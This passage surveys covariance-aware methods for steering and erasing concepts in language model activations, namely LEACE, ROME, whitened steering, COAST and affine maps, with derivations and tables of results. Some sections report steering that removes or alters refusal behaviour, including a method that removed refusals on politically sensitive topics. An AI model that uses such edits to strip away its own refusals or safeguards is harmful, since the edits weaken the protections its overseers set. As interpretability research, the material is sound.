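Σ_all and Σ differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ, so this w is parallel to the readout direction Σ⁻¹δ whenever Σ is invertible. LEACE therefore measures the trait along w but moves the activation along δ.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points. The label Z and the first coordinate X₁ are independent, and each is +1 or −1. The second coordinate is X₂ = X₁ + Z. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the trait, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) do not, so δ = (0, 2). Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives the label exactly, so w points along (−1, 1).

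| Edit | New position of (1, 2) | Mean squared movement | Remaining gap between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal cut along δ | (1, 0) | 2 | none |
| Orthogonal cut along w | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 1 | none |

The cut along δ erases the label, but it also deletes the part of the second coordinate that came from X₁ and was unrelated to the label. The cut along w moves the points least but leaves the class means different, and a threshold on what remains still classifies three of the four points correctly. LEACE sets the second coordinate equal to the first, which removes only Z.

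The saving has a simple form when the two classes are equally common and share a covariance. If d′ is the separation of the classes along δ in standard deviations, and d′_w is their separation along w, the mean squared movements are

orthogonal cut along δ: ‖δ‖²(1/4 + 1/d′²)

LEACE: ‖δ‖²(1/4 + 1/d′_w²)

So LEACE's gain is exactly the improvement from reading the trait with w instead of δ, which is zero when the activations are isotropic. For Σ = diag(100, 1) and δ = (10, 1), the movement is about 124 with orthogonal projection of δ and 76 with LEACE.

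The covariance matters here because the edit has to infer the label from the activation. Belrose and colleagues show that if the label of every activation is known, the smallest edit shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean, and this doesn't depend on Σ. They also prove that LEACE minimises the average movement under every quadratic measure of distance, so, as with Im and Li's result for δ, the optimal edit is the same whether distance is measured by raw length, Mahalanobis distance or output sensitivity.

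### What erasure costs in practice

In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between its hit rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

A harder test removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte for three of the models. SAL is an orthogonal method that does not adjust for correlations between directions.

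| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage and point out that using only SAL would have overstated how much the models rely on parts of speech. But SAL also lacks the step that restores the mean, so it can delete part of the shared offset. Tuomi's experiments on Phi-2 suggest that this alone could do serious harm, and the comparison does not separate the two causes. The random control is also weak, because random directions hold little of the variance when activations are anisotropic.

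LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model produced no valid output. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending P with the orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The blend still maps δ to zero.

Using the covariance also doesn't improve the estimate of δ. Aimoldin and colleagues show that LEACE and the orthogonal cut leave the same share of a shift in new data, because both delete the same estimated difference. The choice of eraser affects only how far everything else moves. In 64 dimensions with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 per pair, removing half of the shift takes 63 pairs, and removing three quarters takes 190.

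### The inverse covariance in ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) changes a fact that a model has learned by editing one weight matrix F in a feed-forward block. The matrix turns an input vector, called a key, into an output. Suppose the key for some subject is k\* and the edit should change the output for that key by u. A rank-one edit has the form

F → F + uaᵀ, with aᵀk\* = 1

For any other key k, the output changes by u(aᵀk). If C is the average of kkᵀ over typical keys, the mean squared disturbance is proportional to aᵀCa, and the smallest disturbance comes from

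a = C⁻¹k\*/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

With C = diag(100, 1) and k\* = (10, 1), using the inverse covariance gives aᵀCa = 0.50, while using k\* itself, rescaled to meet the constraint, gives 0.98. The inverse covariance therefore roughly halves the disturbance to other keys.

Feucht reports that ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys, and asks why the inverse appears only once, with no step to undo the whitening as in LEACE. By the derivation, no such step is needed, because the vector a is used only to measure how much of k\* a key contains and never becomes part of an activation. The vector that moves the activation, u, contains no inverse. C is uncentred, which is appropriate because the offset in a typical key also contributes to the disturbance.

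### Whitened steering vectors and shrinkage

In LEACE and ROME, the inverse covariance appears only in the vector that reads. Whitened steering adds the reading vector itself, usually with a correction called shrinkage:

v = (Σ + γI)⁻¹δ

Along a principal axis with variance λᵢ, v = (Σ + γI)⁻¹δ divides δ's component by λᵢ + γ. Axes with variance well above γ get nearly the full correction, while axes with variance well below γ are all scaled by about 1/γ. At γ = 0, v is the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ. When γ is very large, v is approximately δ/γ. For Σ = diag(100, 1) and δ = (10, 1), the angle between v and δ is 79 degrees at γ = 0, 39 degrees at γ = 10, and 5.5 degrees at γ = 100.

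Without shrinkage, the inverse magnifies errors in the smallest variances. The problem is worst when there are fewer samples than dimensions, because some sample variances are then exactly zero. Along a direction with zero variance, all the training examples of a class project to the same point, so the classes look perfectly separate even if the gap between them is entirely sampling error. The inverse gives this gap the most weight. Pham and colleagues used γ = 0.0001, which multiplies the gap by 10,000 but leaves a component along an axis of variance 1 almost unchanged.

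Having more samples than dimensions reduces the problem but does not remove it. For perfectly isotropic data in many dimensions, with twice as many samples as dimensions, random matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true variance. The estimated κ is then about 34 when the true κ is 1, and whitening with the estimated covariance would correct for anisotropy that does not exist.

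A good γ depends on the scale of the activations. Pham and colleagues used the same value for two models whose steering strengths were 40 and 3,500, which suggests that their activations had very different scales. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* sets the amount of shrinkage from the data with the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which replaces Σ with (1 − ζ)Σ + ζI for some ζ between 0 and 1. This gives the same direction as setting γ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

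*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned models to report when they had been steered, and compared several kinds of vector. In Gemma 2 9B, the Fisher direction had a cosine of 0.24 with the difference in means, an angle of 76 degrees, while the weights of a logistic classifier had a cosine of 0.86 with it. The difference-in-means vectors contrast a concept with 152 neutral words. If the Fisher direction came from the same data, much of the angle could be noise.

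### Direct tests against the difference in means

Few experiments compare whitened vectors with δ for steering language models. Higher values are better in every row of the table. The refusal rows give the percentage of 100 test prompts on which the edit changed refusal behaviour as intended. "Removed" means the edit deleted each activation's component along the vector instead of adding the vector.

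| Test | Model | δ | Fisher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLaS-Bench, answering in a chosen language | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 23.6 |
| Refusal, vector added | Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 89 |
| Refusal, vector added | Gemma 2 27B | 92 | 68 |
| Refusal, vector removed | Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 6 |
| Refusal, vector removed | Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 1 |
| DynaSteer, MATH500 accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.6 | 74.8 |

The refusal results come from Pham and colleagues, and the difference is far larger for removal than for addition. This may be because an orthogonal cut along w leaves the class means apart, as in the four-point example. If sampling noise dominates w, as it probably does here, the cut also removes almost nothing that the model uses. An oblique cut, which measures the component along w and subtracts a multiple of δ, would make better use of the Fisher direction, but Pham and colleagues did not test one.

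By contrast, the results for DynaSteer, the method from *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, favour using the covariance. DynaSteer steers selected attention heads towards states that lead to correct answers, with a separate Fisher direction for each cluster of reasoning steps. Replacing the Fisher directions with differences in means lowered accuracy on all five mathematics and coding benchmarks, by 1.4 to 5 points. The 5-point drop is only two questions out of 40, but chance is a less likely explanation because accuracy fell on all five benchmarks.

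The paper blames the weakness of δ on anisotropy, in particular on uninformative dimensions with very large variance. However, DynaSteer also uses w to decide how hard to push. Its strength for an activation h is

α tanh(max(0, (m − wᵀh)/s))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of wᵀh over the correct examples. An activation that already reads as correct gets no push. With δ in place of w, activations on correct reasoning paths still received 39% as much steering as those on incorrect paths, and the Fisher direction reduced this. The comparison therefore changes the reading and the moving together, and better reading might explain the whole gain. To find out, one could set the strength with w and push along δ.

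Two other features may have helped the Fisher direction in DynaSteer. It is computed within a single attention head, which has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so the covariance is easier to estimate. It also uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which is much stronger than a tiny fixed γ when data are scarce.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) also uses a shrunken inverse, computed from the covariance of activations on prompts that the model answers. On an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method removed refusals on politically sensitive topics while preserving refusals of harmful requests. The smaller dataset in the paper has only 562 answered prompts, so γ alone sets the correction in most directions. The full method also weights the examples, steers several layers, and searches for settings that barely change other answers. The results therefore show that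 a shrunken direction can steer well, but they don't establish that the covariance was responsible.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used a partly whitened vector, Σ^(−1/2)δ, to try to correct language models' errors on medical questions. The vector had a cosine of 0.86 with δ and affected accuracy less than δ did, lowering it by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. No steering method in the study reliably improved accuracy, so at best the whitened vector did less harm. The formula also has a problem, because Σ^(−1/2)δ is the difference in means written in whitened coordinates, and converting it back to the original coordinates before adding it to an activation gives δ again.

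### Penalising movement along high-variance directions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that standard methods implicitly assume isotropic non-target features. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in an activation's alignment with those features. If f is a random non-target feature and s is the step, this is

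E[(fᵀs)²] = sᵀE[ffᵀ]s

COAST replaces E[ffᵀ] with M = E[hhᵀ], computed from ordinary text, because the features can't all be listed. It keeps the activation's length, fixes its cosine with a target direction, and chooses the position that minimises sᵀMs. If M is proportional to the identity, this reduces to ordinary spherical steering.

This penalty is nearly the opposite of a Mahalanobis penalty, because it penalises steps along high-variance axes more heavily. Without the length constraint, the step with the smallest penalty that raises the projection onto δ by a fixed amount would be proportional to M⁻¹δ. COAST therefore shifts the step towards a whitened direction, but the fixed length prevents the very long steps that an inverse can produce. Because M is uncentred, the method also penalises changes along the offset.

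Whether to penalise movement in high-variance or low-variance directions depends on which the later layers are more sensitive to. COAST's penalty makes sense if G resembles M, which would mean that the model is most sensitive in directions where its activations are large and variable. On average, Lee and Heimersheim's results on GPT-2 Small somewhat support this, but they cover only one layer of one small model.

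Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST has up to 20% higher accuracy on unrelated tasks than plain addition at the same steering success, using 0.9% to 4% more computation. They also report more successful steering than with the spherical method. This comparison is more relevant because COAST becomes the spherical method when M is replaced with the identity. Across six benchmarks on Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage and accuracy had correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because stronger steering probably both increases collateral damage and lowers accuracy, and other measures of distance might correlate with accuracy just as well.

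### The causal inner product

The causal inner product uses the covariance of the rows of the output matrix (the unembedding) instead of the covariance of activations. In their 2024 work on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues wanted a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. As Feucht explains, they obtain it by whitening with the covariance of all the output rows. In symbols, if t_y is the row for token y, the inner product of two differences between rows, a and b, is

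aᵀCov(t_y)⁻¹b

where the covariance gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight.

Cov(t_y) is closely related to the output-layer matrix H, which weights the same rows by the model's current prediction. The two are equal if the model assigns every token the same probability. Multiplying a probe by Cov(t_y)⁻¹ thus approximates a small step of dual steering, using one fixed matrix instead of a different H for each context. The approximation may be poor when only a few tokens are plausible.

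Critics objected that this whitening makes even random sets of words look orthogonal, which follows largely from algebra. After whitening, the average squared length of a row is d, and the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows is also d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, whatever the tokens mean, and random directions have cosines of the same size. So finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular after whitening is very weak evidence that the model represents them as independent.

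The critics also objected that joy and sadness come out as unrelated, when one would expect them to be opposites. Park and colleagues replied that a context can make both words more likely, so the two concepts can vary separately and need not have a negative cosine. They also added results on a hierarchy of word meanings, with random-shuffling controls that the critics considered much better. The critics were still worried about what the geometry implies for steering.

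This exchange does not undermine the definition of the inner product or its use for converting a readout into a step. Whitening does not guarantee that related words align more closely than shuffled ones, so finding that they do would still be informative. Orthogonality is informative only when it is compared with a shuffled control.

### Matching the covariance as well as the mean

Adding δ gives trait-free activations the right mean but leaves their covariance unchanged. Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed affine steering, which can correct both. If the two classes have covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the map is

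h → μ₊ + A(h − μ₋)

A = Σ₋^(−1/2)(Σ₋^(1/2)Σ₊Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₋^(−1/2)

so that AΣ₋A = Σ₊. Of all the affine maps that match both the mean and the covariance, this one moves the activations least. For Σ₋ = diag(100, 1) and Σ₊ = diag(25, 4), A is diag(0.5, 2), which halves each activation's deviation from the mean on the long axis and doubles it on the short one.

If Σ₊ = Σ₋, A is the identity and the map just adds δ, so anisotropy alone is no reason to use the map. It helps only if the two covariances differ, and it then requires estimating both and inverting one. An error in estimating a small variance can make A greatly stretch activations in a direction that should hardly change.

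The available comparisons are discouraging. On all three models in Wang and colleagues' tests, a map of this family did worse against FishBack than the difference in means did. Linear-AcT, which avoids inverting a full covariance, did not beat the difference in means on any of the four benchmarks that Xenos and colleagues ran on Gemma-2-9B.

Pham and colleagues' method, HiDRA, uses differences in variance without estimating a covariance. It multiplies an activation by a random matrix to get 8,192 numbers, shrinks the negative ones, adds a difference in means computed in this larger space, and maps the result back. Because only negative numbers shrink, the average of the new coordinates depends on the variance of the old ones, so two classes with the same mean but different variances can have different means there. On five models, HiDRA raised the success rate in refusal tests by 1 to 6 points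 over steering with the ordinary difference in means. The gain is small, and Pham and colleagues tried two settings of the shrinking step.

### Which fault each correction repairs

These methods correct different problems, so evidence that one works does not show that whitening works in general. None of them helps when the later layers do not use the direction that separates the classes.

| Fault | Correction | Main requirement or risk |
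|---|---|---|
| Erasing a trait also removes unrelated information | LEACE | Oblique projection can lengthen activations |
| Editing a weight changes the output for other inputs | Inverse covariance in ROME | Needs a large sample of typical keys |
| Noise in other directions obscures the trait | Σ⁻¹δ with shrinkage, used for reading | Needs many samples or a well-chosen γ |
| A plain mean contains the shared offset | Mean-centring | Both samples must share the offset |
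| The contrast includes a confound | Contrastive Covariance Steering | Other concepts must show the same confound |
| Equal steps disturb the output unequally | FishBack, or COAST without derivatives | COAST assumes that sensitivity follows M |
| A probe at the output layer serves as a step | Causal inner product | One matrix stands in for every context |
| The classes differ in spread as well as mean | Covariance-matching affine map | Needs two accurate covariances |
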